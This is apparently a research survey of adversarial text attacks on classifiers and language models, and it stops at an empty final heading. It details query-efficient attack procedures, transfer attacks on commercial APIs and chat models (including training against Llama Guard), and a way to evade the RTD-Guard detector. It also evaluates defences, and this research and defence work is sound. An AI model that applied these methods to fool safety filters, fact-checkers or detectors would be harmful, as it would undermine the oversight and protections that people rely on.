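In *Know Thine Enemy* (2024), Przybyła, McGill and Saggion built XARELLO for an attacker who repeatedly attacks the same misinformation classifier and learns from earlier successes and failures. Their later paper, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), notes that this learning can greatly reduce the number of later queries but might not be possible if the victim changes often. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) rejects reinforcement learning against commercial fact-checkers because each training step needs a query, and the services charge for queries and limit their rate.

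### Success over many candidates

A weak generator can have a high success rate if the attacker may submit many candidates. Suppose each candidate has a 3% chance of fooling the victim. With 48 independent candidates, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.77

A paper could therefore report a 77% success rate for a model whose output fails 97% of the time.

Real candidates aren't independent, for two reasons. First, some texts are easier to attack than others. If half the texts had a 6% chance per candidate and the other half had no chance, the average would still be 3%, but the attack would succeed on only 47% of texts. Second, the candidates for one text resemble each other. Beam search often produces 48 versions of the same change, and if that change doesn't fool the victim, most of them fail.

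The effect was large in Roth and colleagues' question-classification results. Against BERT, an average of 1.9 of the untrained paraphraser's 48 candidates succeeded. If that average covers all texts, each candidate had a 4% chance of success, and if candidates succeeded independently, at least one would succeed on about 86% of texts. The actual rate was 42.2%.

### Hard-label search with few queries

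Many hard-label attacks, including the 2020 genetic-algorithm attack, start from a randomly altered text that the victim model misclassifies, then make it more like the original.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, try to do this with as few queries as possible:

1. Replace random words with random synonyms of the same part of speech until the label changes. Then put back some of the original words.
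2. Pick one of the positions that still differ from the original, and propose another synonym for it.
3. Score the proposed text without using the victim. Submit it only if it passes a partly random test.
4. If the victim still gives the wrong label, restore any original words that the attack can do without, and record which positions were involved. Return to step 2 until the queries run out.

The test comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The attack accepts a move from the current text x* to the proposal x′ according to

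α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x*|x′)] / [π(x*) · g(x′|x*)])

The score π is the product of two parts. One is higher for positions that have often been involved in label changes on this text. The other rates the quality of the text, with half its weight on changing fewer words and the rest on similarity, grammar and perplexity. The g terms adjust for similarity to the original. If the proposal scores half as much as the current text and the g terms cancel, α is 0.5. The attack compares α with a random number, so it sometimes accepts a worse text and can later revise a choice that greedy search would have fixed. (The perplexity term as printed rewards less fluent text, which is probably a slip.)

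Guo and colleagues based the query limits for each dataset on the average number of queries that TextFooler needs, which was 110 for the short film reviews and 733 for IMDB. These are the results against BERT with the smallest limits:

| Texts | Average words | Query limit | Success, hard-label attacks | Success, TextFooler | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by next-best hard-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
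| MR film reviews | 20 | 50 | 90.7% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| AG news | 43 | 100 | 78.0% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 200 | 97.1% | 32.2% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 400 | 87.3% | 40.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

LBA and the four other hard-label attacks have the same success rate because they all use the same random start. Their later steps only improve the text. LBA gets close to the original with fewer queries, but this advantage shrinks when queries are plentiful. With 150 queries on the short film reviews, LBA changed 12.1% of the words, while the next-best attack changed 14.4%.

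Attacks with less information beat TextFooler, which uses the victim's probabilities, but TextFooler needs about 20 of its 50 queries on a short review to rank the words. It also rejects replacements that lower sentence similarity too much, whereas the random start filters only by part of speech. The comparison shows that changing a label takes few queries when the attacker may change many words, but it isn't evidence that labels are more useful to an attacker than probabilities.

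Under the same limits, the hard-label attacks also worked against chat models used as classifiers, though none of the models tested is current. On the short film reviews, the attacks succeeded on 89.6% of texts against Llama 2, 96.6% against Vicuna and 71.7% against a GPT-4o-mini variant. The Yelp rates were lower, at 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7% respectively.

*PivotAttack* avoids the random start, on the grounds that working back from a heavily altered text wastes queries. It begins with the original and looks for a small "pivot set", words that hold the label in place as long as they stay unchanged. For a candidate set S, it estimates

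p_S = P(label unchanged | words in S kept, others disturbed)

In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping only "great" was not quite enough to preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" was enough. The attack then replaces those words with near-synonyms. It uses a bandit method to choose which sets of words to test, giving more queries to sets whose ranking is still uncertain.

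With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack reports better results than seven other hard-label attacks. Neither PivotAttack nor LBA was tested against the other, so it's unclear which starting point is better. LBA's results suggest that starting from a heavily altered text need not waste many queries, since 50 were enough to reduce the changes to 14% of the words. PivotAttack can give up early on texts whose label looks too stable to change, which saves queries but doesn't make any attack more efficient.

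### Preparing the attack on other models

An attacker can avoid most queries by searching on substitute models and sending the victim only the finished texts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, did this with four substitutes at a time. When the victim was BERT, they were ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. For each text, the attack works as follows:

1. Generate many random sets of weights for the four substitutes, and choose four sets that differ strongly from each other. The choice uses a determinantal point process, which favours varied selections.
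2. For each set of weights, delete every word in turn to see which matter most to the weighted substitutes. Replace words with synonyms that lower the substitutes' confidence, until the text is slightly beyond the permitted amount of change.
3. Restore the least useful changes until the text is back within the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times per set of weights, which gives as many as 40 candidates.
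4. Make a few further synonym swaps in each candidate and measure the substitutes' average confidence in the correct label. Send the victim the ten candidates with the lowest averages.

The last step looks for texts that still fool the substitutes after small changes, since a text that depends on one exact wording may exploit a quirk of those models. The attack succeeds if any of the ten texts fools the victim, and it needs only the predicted labels. These are the results against BERT:

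| Texts | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Best of six query-based attacks, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| AG news | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 45.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 99.1% | 45.4% |

On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack also had a success rate of 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud's sentiment service and 75.3% against Google's. The best query-based attacks used ten times as many queries and reached 59.8% against Alibaba's service and 37.1% against Google's. Against Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, SEP-Attack succeeded on 64 to 73% of Yelp reviews but only 32 to 42% of news articles.

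Little of this strength comes from the paper's more elaborate steps. On AG news, the full attack succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 57.3% with random weights and 58.4% without the final selection. On Yelp, the selection step adds 0.3 percentage points if the full attack's success rate is 93.0%, as in the main results. The ablation gives 99.1% for the same test, which would make the benefit larger. Most of the success seems to come from searching thoroughly on several similar models and making ten attempts.

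### Why published counts are hard to compare

Some published counts are limits set by the experimenter, not the number of queries the attack needed. Chen and colleagues list 1,000 queries for each of four hard-label attacks on MNLI matched, next to 15 for RL-ATTACK, and warn that the counts aren't directly comparable. All four attacks left the victim with exactly 2.9% accuracy. They probably shared a random start, as in the LBA tests, and used most of the 1,000 queries to improve texts that already fooled the victim.

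A low query limit can also make an attack look weak. In SEP-Attack's comparison, TextFooler had 100 queries per IMDB review, so on a review of average length it used them all before it finished ranking the words. It succeeded on 7.1% of the reviews, but in 2019 it fooled BERT on most IMDB reviews, using over 1,100 queries on average.

Success rates depend on how a study defines success, even when the query limit is the same. Both new studies tested HQA-Attack, a hard-label attack from 2023, against BERT with 100 queries per short film review. Its success rate was 61.4% in the SEP-Attack paper and 93.6% in the LBA paper, probably because the SEP-Attack paper set a distance limit of 0.15, apparently 15% of the words, while the LBA paper accepted any change of label. HQA-Attack changed 16.2% of the words on average in the LBA paper's test. The victim models also differed. The SEP-Attack paper's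 copy of BERT classified 96.7% of the reviews correctly before the attack, compared with 84 to 86% in earlier studies.

It isn't always clear what the average number of queries covers. Roth and colleagues describe their counts for older attacks as queries per attacked text in one place and queries per adversarial example found in another. They report 52 queries for TextFooler, which succeeded on 67.7% of their film reviews. That means 52 queries per success if the count is per adversarial example found, but about 77 if it is per attacked text.

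### Is learning the only way to make attacks cheap?

The table compares query counts for several attacks on short film reviews, with each count taken as queries per attacked text. The victim models and constraints differ between studies, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Attack | Victim | Queries per text | Success | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | BERT | At most 10 | 70.2% | At most 14 |
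| LBA | BERT | 50 | 90.7% | 55 |
| Trained paraphraser (Roth and colleagues) | DistilBERT | 48 | 85.5% | 56 |
| TextFooler | DistilBERT | 52 | 67.7% | 77 |
| Beam search with word changes, insertions and deletions | DistilBERT | 976 | 93.9% | 1,039 |

Search-based attacks can succeed with few queries. LBA keeps nothing from one text to the next, yet it uses about as many queries per success as the trained paraphraser, before counting the paraphraser's training. SEP-Attack uses fewer than either, without training an attacker.

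But an attacker using the trained paraphraser doesn't need to spend 48 queries on each text. On average, 19.6 of its 48 candidates fooled the victim, so an attacker with plenty of texts could submit one random candidate for each and succeed about 41% of the time. That works out to 2.4 queries per success, the fewest in the table. Learning therefore seems to require the fewest queries per new text, but the attacker needs a great many texts to benefit. Even if training took a single pass of 163,000 queries, the paraphraser would have to produce about 13,800 successful examples before its total query count, including training, fell below SEP-Attack's.

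Training queries don't have to go to the final victim either. For their chat-model experiments, Chen and colleagues trained RL-ATTACK on Llama Guard, a safety classifier that takes few resources to query, and then used it on three other models. The trained version left a smaller share of safe answers than the untrained one in all six tests. The share fell from 61.5% to 42.0% in one test, but only from 84.4% to 84.0% in another.

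Instead of queries, SEP-Attack needs several substitute models trained for the same task, and its search is slow. The search took about 21 seconds on AG News and 245 seconds on Yelp, apparently per text. At that speed, attacking 10,000 Yelp reviews would take about 28 days on one machine. Roth and colleagues say their trained model can write an adversarial example in milliseconds.

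## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

An attack that is fast and uses few resources can still be useless, because a new prediction is an error only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. The success rate counts every new prediction, even when the correct label has changed, because the software compares the victim model's prediction with the original text's label.

The risk differs by kind of attack:

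- **Typos** usually keep the meaning, but readers see them. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give a garbled line of Shakespeare, "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" A reader can recover the sentence but would never take it for ordinary writing.
- **Synonyms** can read smoothly and reverse a judgement. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling". BERT then called the review negative, which is hardly a mistake.
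- **Rewritten sentences** can drop or add content. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, describe the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. The language model Mistral-7B, asked to disguise the claim, gave the correct year, 2007, and added a rumour about 2005. The fact-checking model no longer rejected the claim, but the original falsehood had gone.

### Human studies of word swaps

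Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers whether TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues preserved the meaning of the texts they changed. For each attack and dataset, they collected ten ratings on each of 100 successful examples. The workers compared the original and altered texts and rated how far they agreed that the meaning was preserved, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). The workers often disagreed with each other, and on average only about five of the ten gave the most common answer.

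In another task, workers read short film reviews and judged whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They mistook 43% of TextFooler's reviews for real ones and 19% of the real reviews for altered ones.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to find stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the results against BERT.

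| Texts | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning score, original limits | Meaning score, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI, inference | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI, inference | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

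The word limit reduces attack success the most. Removing it raises the success rate on the MR reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence limit raises it to 28.7% and removing the grammar checker to 11.6%.

These falls don't measure how many of the original successes were invalid, because strict limits also reject texts that readers would accept, and a text's meaning can change while its correct label stays the same. When TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", the phrase became absurd, but the reviewer's verdict was the same.

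Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 participants judge over 3,000 film and business reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT. One of the nine was an early version of the greedy attack that Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*. Participants first saw each text without its other version, labelled it positive or negative, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared the two versions of a text and rated how well the meaning survived, from 1 to 4.

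| Attack | Source of replacements | Original label kept | Suspected as altered | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA, a genetic attack | Embedding | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Greedy attack (Kuleshov and colleagues) | Embedding | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Embedding | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of Alzantot's attack | Embedding | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
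| BERT-ATTACK | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

Participants disagreed with the official label on 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. When labeling BAE's and CLARE's texts, participants did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Both attacks take their replacements from a masked language model, whose suggestions fit the context but can change the meaning.

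Texts altered by the four attacks that use embeddings did not differ significantly from the originals in validity. Kuleshov and colleagues had reported in their own check that people classified altered and original texts about equally well and rated their writing quality similarly. The results here support the first finding, but participants suspected almost two thirds of the texts altered by Kuleshov and colleagues' attack.

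Changing more words made texts look more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on validity. Even one badly chosen adjective can reverse the meaning of a short review.

TextFooler's altered texts kept their label in 85.9% of cases, although they scored only 2.47 out of 4 for meaning. The strict limits of Morris and colleagues therefore probably rejected many texts that were real adversarial examples for a sentiment classifier. In other tasks, a small change in meaning is more likely to change the label. *AdvExpander* (2020) tested TextFooler on QQP, where the classifier decides whether two questions are duplicates, and human accuracy on the altered texts fell to 71.5%. It attributes most of the drop to poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". A film review could keep its sentiment after that swap, but a question about mechanised engineers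 no longer duplicates one about mechanical engineers.

### Text rewritten by language models

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only word replacement, so their results can't be extended to whole rewritten sentences. Cen and colleagues studied whole-sentence rewrites using 400 false claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrote each claim in five ways, without feedback from the system under attack. A rewrite counted as valid only if the original false claim could still be recovered from it.

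Two experts labelled 400 of the 4,000 rewrites, including some that didn't fool either victim model. The published error rates imply that the experts accepted 180 of the 400 (45%) as keeping the original meaning. To cover the rest, Cen and colleagues built an automatic check that splits a claim into facts and uses an inference model to test whether the rewrite still implies each one. The check agreed with the experts on 87.5% of the sample.

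The table gives success rates against two fact-checking models, one based on Gemma-7B and one on BERT. "Valid" counts only the successes that passed the automatic check.

| Instruction | Writer | Gemma: all | Gemma: valid | BERT: all | BERT: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword casually | GPT-4.1 | 17.1% | 2.4% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| | Mistral-7B | 40.5% | 4.8% | 25.7% | 9.7% |
| Make the claim more complex | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.7% |
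| | Mistral-7B | 68.3% | 8.8% | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| Mix in other facts | GPT-4.1 | 16.5% | 8.3% | 31.1% | 13.3% |
| | Mistral-7B | 37.1% | 4.3% | 58.6% | 14.2% |
| Leave out or weaken details | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% | 2.1% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| | Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 0.3% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| Add unsupported details | GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| | Mistral-7B | 41.9% | 6.7% | 39.0% | 12.7% |

The largest fall, from 78.4% to 0.3%, is weak evidence about language models in general, because the model was told to do exactly what the validity check forbids. The complex rewrites are more informative. Against BERT, Mistral-7B looked much stronger than GPT-4.1 before the validity check, but GPT-4.1 had more than three times as many valid successes. A more capable model may preserve the claim's meaning more often, but two models are too few to establish that, and neither is current.

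Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 rewrites that had fooled the victim model but failed the validity check. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still fooled the victim model, so the change in meaning had probably caused most of the original successes.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* reports a better result for a language model. 349 raters judged whether personal stories followed realistically from three-sentence summaries of the originals. Rewrites by Llama 3.3 were rated about as highly as the original stories. Rewrites by people were rated lower, and the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated ones before comparing the attacks. But a short summary omits most of a story's names, times and minor events, so a rewrite could lose them and still get a good rating. The researchers had already excluded 52 of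 Llama's 330 runs because at least one rewrite in each was more than 20 words shorter than the original.

*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) used an even looser test. Three annotators checked 300 texts that large language models had rewritten to fool detectors of machine-written text, and found at least 92% fluent and faithful to the topic. The *Reign Over Me* rewrite would pass, since it is fluent and still about the film's date. Much of the gap between 92% and 45% may therefore come from differences in the question the judges answered.

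Some researchers use a language model to judge whether the meaning has changed. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the short film reviews from their 50-query hard-label tests. It judged 66.2% of LBA's altered reviews consistent with the originals, compared with 61 to 66% for the other four attacks. If GPT-4o is right, counting only the consistent reviews would reduce LBA's success rate from 90.7% to about 60%. However, the same kind of attack fooled a GPT-4o-mini variant on 71.7% of such reviews, so it may also have fooled GPT-4o into judging some reviews inconsistent when their meaning had not changed.

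### Where automatic measures go wrong

Human labels are slow and expensive, so most studies also use automatic scores, and each score has its own blind spots.

**Embedding similarity** is high for texts on the same subject, even if they make different claims, like the earlier sentences about buying an iPad and buying a laptop. Kassem and Saad compared three attacks on BERT-base and found average similarities of 73.6% for TPRL, 74.5% for SCPN and 74.6% for style transfer, although annotators had accepted TPRL's texts more than twice as often as style transfer's. In the FEVER experiments, requiring a similarity of at least 0.65 lowered the success rate of GPT-4.1's omissions against Gemma only from 41.1% to 40.3%, while the validity check lowered it to 2.1%.

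Edit distance penalises good paraphrases. Changing "The film is worth seeing" to "I recommend this film" keeps the verdict but takes many character edits, while inserting "not" reverses the verdict with only a few. BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share, has a similar weakness. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), Yelp reviews altered by HotFlip had high BLEU scores, but people rated them as poor paraphrases.

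A typo can raise perplexity even when a reader still recognises the word. A sentence of 12 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3 has a perplexity of e³, or about 20. If a typo splits one word into three tokens with negative log-probabilities of 10 each, the average rises to (11 × 3 + 3 × 10)/14 = 4.5 and the perplexity to about 90. Perplexity can also stay low when a fluent rewrite changes the meaning. Of Mistral-7B's complex rewrites, 90.0% fooled BERT, and 89.4% did so with a perplexity of 100 or less.

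Grammar checkers don't match human judgement either. Participants in the 2023 study said 40.6% of the altered texts contained new grammar errors, while the LanguageTool checker found errors in only 17.7%. Morris and colleagues had recommended automatic checking because grammar follows rules, but readers may also count odd word choices as errors.

Mutual implication avoids some of these problems. It is the average of two probabilities: that the first text implies the second, and that the second implies the first. Buying an iPad doesn't imply buying a laptop, and buying a laptop doesn't imply buying an iPad, so that pair should score close to 0. A good paraphrase should score close to 1 however many words it changes. In the comparison of the three attacks, TPRL averaged 89.9%, SCPN 80.6% and style transfer 58.3%, the same order as in the human judgements.

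Averaging the two probabilities can let through a paraphrase that loses part of the meaning. If a paraphrase shortens "The film is long and dull" to "The film is dull", the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.05. Their average, 0.515, would just pass TPRL's cutoff of 0.5, although the paraphrase has lost a detail. Using the lower probability would reject it. Annotators rejected 28% of TPRL's texts, so a high average doesn't guarantee validity either. TPRL had an advantage on this measure because its reward included mutual implication.

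### Why attacks exploit these errors

Even a fairly accurate filter can leave many invalid successes, because texts with a changed meaning are more likely to get a new label. Suppose an attack generates 1,000 texts, and the original label is still correct for 900 of them (the valid texts) but not for the other 100. The victim model gives a new label to 2% of the valid texts, or 18, and to 60% of the invalid ones, or 60. If a filter accepts every valid text and removes 90% of the invalid ones, 18 valid and 6 invalid successes remain. A quarter of the reported successes are then invalid, even though only a tenth of the generated texts were.

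Training makes this worse, because the attack becomes more likely to write texts like those six if they receive high rewards. Roth and colleagues' paraphraser similarly learned to add "but there is something" to reviews.

How an attack changes a text's meaning depends on the measure used to reward it. If the reward is for embedding similarity, the attack can swap one product or number for another. If it is for low edit distance, the attack can insert a "not", and if it is for low perplexity, the attack can write a fluent sentence that makes a different claim. A reward for mutual implication might lead the attack to drop details, or to find sentences that fool the inference model as well as the victim.

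Search-based attacks have a milder form of the problem. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tracks a greedy attack on four IMDB reviews. As the victim model's error grew, the number of changed words rose quickly and the similarity score fell. The paper's own attack treats the victim's error, the number of changed words and similarity as three separate goals, so it doesn't need fixed weights to balance them. That can limit unnecessary changes, but it can't correct a similarity score that is wrong. Kassem and Saad also suggest replacing TPRL's single reward with separate goals.

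A more reliable evaluation would check meaning with a measure that the attack did not use in training or search, and would have people label a sample of the successful altered texts.

### What a fair comparison would need

To compare character, word and sentence attacks, researchers would need to run them on the same texts against the same copy of the victim model, with one query limit that covers every candidate. They would also need to count training queries separately.

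Putting attacks under the same constraints can change which one succeeds more often. Morris and colleagues tested the search methods of TextFooler and the genetic attack under the same constraints on short film reviews. Genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of the reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. Earlier published rates had suggested the opposite order. But genetic search used 3,226 queries per text and greedy search used 77, so the test doesn't show which is better with an equal number of queries.

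Constraints are harder to equalise between attacks that change characters, words or whole sentences. A limit on changed words rules out most paraphrases, and a grammar check rules out typos. Researchers could compare attacks more fairly by adjusting each one's filters until readers accept the same share of texts from each, and then comparing success rates. Otherwise, they can multiply success rate by validity. An attack with 90% success and 60% validity produces valid examples for 54% of texts, while one with 60% success and 95% validity produces them for 57%.

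The judges should label each altered text without seeing the original, with unaltered texts mixed in to measure how often people disagree with the official labels. They should answer questions about meaning and naturalness separately. Morris and colleagues found that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share many words, even if their meanings differ, so asking about similarity favours attacks that change only a word or two. The human results for AEG and TPRL aren't comparable because their judges had different instructions.

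Samples also need to be large enough to estimate validity precisely. *Q-FAKER* (2025) sensibly asked its four evaluators about label, meaning and naturalness separately, but used only 50 pairs per dataset. If the true validity is 80%, a sample of 50 texts has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) covered character-, word- and sentence-level changes with 31 graduate students, but it tested how noticeable the changes were, not whether the texts kept their labels.

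The deception study comes closer to equal conditions, although it compares people with a language model rather than comparing granularities. The people and the model attacked the same classifier with the same instructions and up to ten attempts. As a control, Llama also paraphrased the stories without being told to deceive. One plain paraphrase made the classifier accept 35.4% of the false stories as true, compared with 53.8% for the first deliberate attempt. A comparison of granularities would need similar controls, such as random typos and random synonyms, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of changing the text at all.

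## Which defences work against which kind of attack?

A defender can repair a text before classifying it, flag it as suspicious, or train the classifier on altered texts. Repair suits typos, because a misspelled word usually still resembles the correct one. A badly chosen synonym is spelled correctly, but it may be flagged because it looks out of place in its sentence. A fluent rewrite may contain neither misspellings nor out-of-place words, which leaves training as the main option.

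### Repairing misspelled words

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word recognition model in front of the classifier. The model takes in the whole sentence and outputs a correctly spelled version of each word. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "wonderful" and "wodnerful" have the same representation. They added random typos to film reviews and trained the model to restore the original words, which requires no class labels.

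The main model has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. When it can't identify a word, the defender can leave the word unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or pass it to a second model trained on a larger collection of reviews. Using the second model worked best. When every longer word contained a typo, the two models together got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 11.2% for After the Deadline, an open-source spelling checker.

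A single well-chosen character edit lowered the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%, and word recognition raised it to 75%. When the attacker could only swap two neighbouring letters, accuracy was 64.1% without a defence, 69.2% after training on such typos and 88.3% with word recognition.

A recogniser that makes fewer mistakes doesn't always protect the classifier better, because the attacker needs only one output that causes an error. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also measure sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of edits tried. If 200 typos lead to 10 different corrected sentences, the sensitivity is 0.05. If they lead to 60, it is 0.30, and the attacker has six times as many inputs to try on the classifier. Leaving unknown words unchanged raises sensitivity, since every typo then reaches the classifier as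 a different input.

Correction also assumes that the altered word still resembles the original. The attack in *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (Huang and Chen, 2024) breaks this assumption in Chinese. It can replace the Chinese word for "naive" with correctly spelled Chinese characters that sound like the English word "naive" but mean "take clothes". One defence the paper explores tries to recover the original word from a graph of such associations, which requires the defender to know what kinds of association the attacker uses.

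### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no allowed change can make the classifier mislabel a given text. Robust accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly in every version the attacker is allowed to write. Testing with an attack can overestimate it, because the attack may miss a damaging version. Certified training calculates a lower bound instead, which may be too pessimistic:

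certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ post-attack accuracy

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) say in *Robust Encodings* that the bounds available at the time were too loose to guarantee anything for models as large as BERT. They instead replace each word with a code before the text reaches the classifier, and give the same code to words that an attacker's typos could turn into the same string. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut" with one edit. If the two words share a code, "aut" can have that code too, so the typo doesn't change what the classifier receives.

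Giving every word the same code would remove the effect of all typos but make classification impossible. Jones and colleagues therefore group words to balance two goals, giving each word's typos few different codes and keeping common words distinguishable. A typo that could come from several words gets the code of the most common one.

The codes make exact robust accuracy practical to compute. If each word in a ten-word sentence has 100 possible typos, the sentence has 101¹⁰ versions, or about 10²⁰. But if eight of the words each have one possible code and the other two each have two, there are only four coded sentences to test.

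BERT with these codes averaged 71.3% robust accuracy over six tasks against an attacker who could put one typo in every word. BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' typo corrector averaged 35.3% under a simple greedy attack, and a stronger attack might have lowered this further. Training on texts with added typos gave 12.2%.

### What happens when the attacker ignores the restrictions

Both defences assume that the attacker follows five restrictions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested these restrictions with their character attack, Charmer, relaxing one at a time on film reviews. The table shows Charmer's success rates against BERT with each defence.

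| What the attacker may do | Typo corrector | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all five restrictions | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Also edit words of fewer than four letters | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Also edit the same word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Also edit the last letter of a word | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Also edit the first letter of a word | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Also use characters other than lowercase letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
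| Ignore all five restrictions | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee still holds for the permitted typos, but these results show that the permitted set leaves out changes that real attackers use, such as adding or removing a space. Without restrictions, Charmer needed 1.3 edits on average against BERT with the corrector, slightly fewer than the 1.5 it needed against BERT alone. But some of the extra successes may be invalid, because an attacker who can edit last letters can also change a sentence's meaning, for example by turning "now" into "not".

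The defences also lower BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, from 92.4% to 88.5% with the corrector and to 83.9% with the encodings.

### Detecting replaced words

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, detect word swaps with part of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. ELECTRA's training uses two networks. One hides some of the words in a text and fills the gaps with plausible alternatives, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell which words are replacements. An attacker who swaps synonyms makes a similar kind of change, so RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training:

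1. Give every token a probability of being a replacement.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. Submit the original and the masked text to the classifier, which takes two queries.
4. Take the class that the classifier chose for the unmasked text, and square the change in its probability. Flag the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which means a change of more than 0.3.

In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", which switched the classifier's label from science and technology to world news, with a probability of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked most of the altered phrase and one unchanged word, and the classifier then gave science and technology a probability of 0.96. That left at most 0.04 for world news, so its probability fell by at least 0.50. The square of that drop is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

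Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on texts that four word-level attacks generated against BERT. TF-adj is TextFooler with the strict limits set by Morris and colleagues. The table shows the share of adversarial texts each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of genuine texts. The perplexity detector flags texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns a low probability.

| Attack | RTD-Guard: AG News | IMDB | Yelp | Perplexity: AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
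|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 69.5% | 43.9% | 39.8% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 66.2% | 33.3% | 37.6% |
| BAE | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 17.8% |
| TF-adj | 100% | 96.3% | 100% | 31.4% | 24.6% | 13.9% |

RTD-Guard detected BAE and TF-adj, whose replacements fit the context better, about as well as the other two attacks. Perplexity did much worse on BAE and TF-adj. RTD-Guard also beat detectors that use the classifier's gradients or internal features in most of the tests. Zhu and colleagues explain that gradients identify the words that matter most to the prediction, which in a genuine review include those that express the opinion. Masking them changes the prediction and causes a false alarm. RTD-Guard's discriminator flags words that don't fit, which in genuine text are more often names or rare terms.

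A false-alarm rate of 10% is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are adversarial. A detector that catches 98% of attacks with a 10% false-alarm rate flags 98 adversarial messages and 990 genuine ones, so about nine in ten alarms are false. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

The attacks were also not designed to evade RTD-Guard, since Zhu and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of existing adversarial texts. ELECTRA's discriminator is public, so an attacker could run it locally and reject any replacement it rates as suspicious, without extra queries to the victim model. It is unknown how well RTD-Guard would detect such attacks.

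### No tests on rewritten sentences

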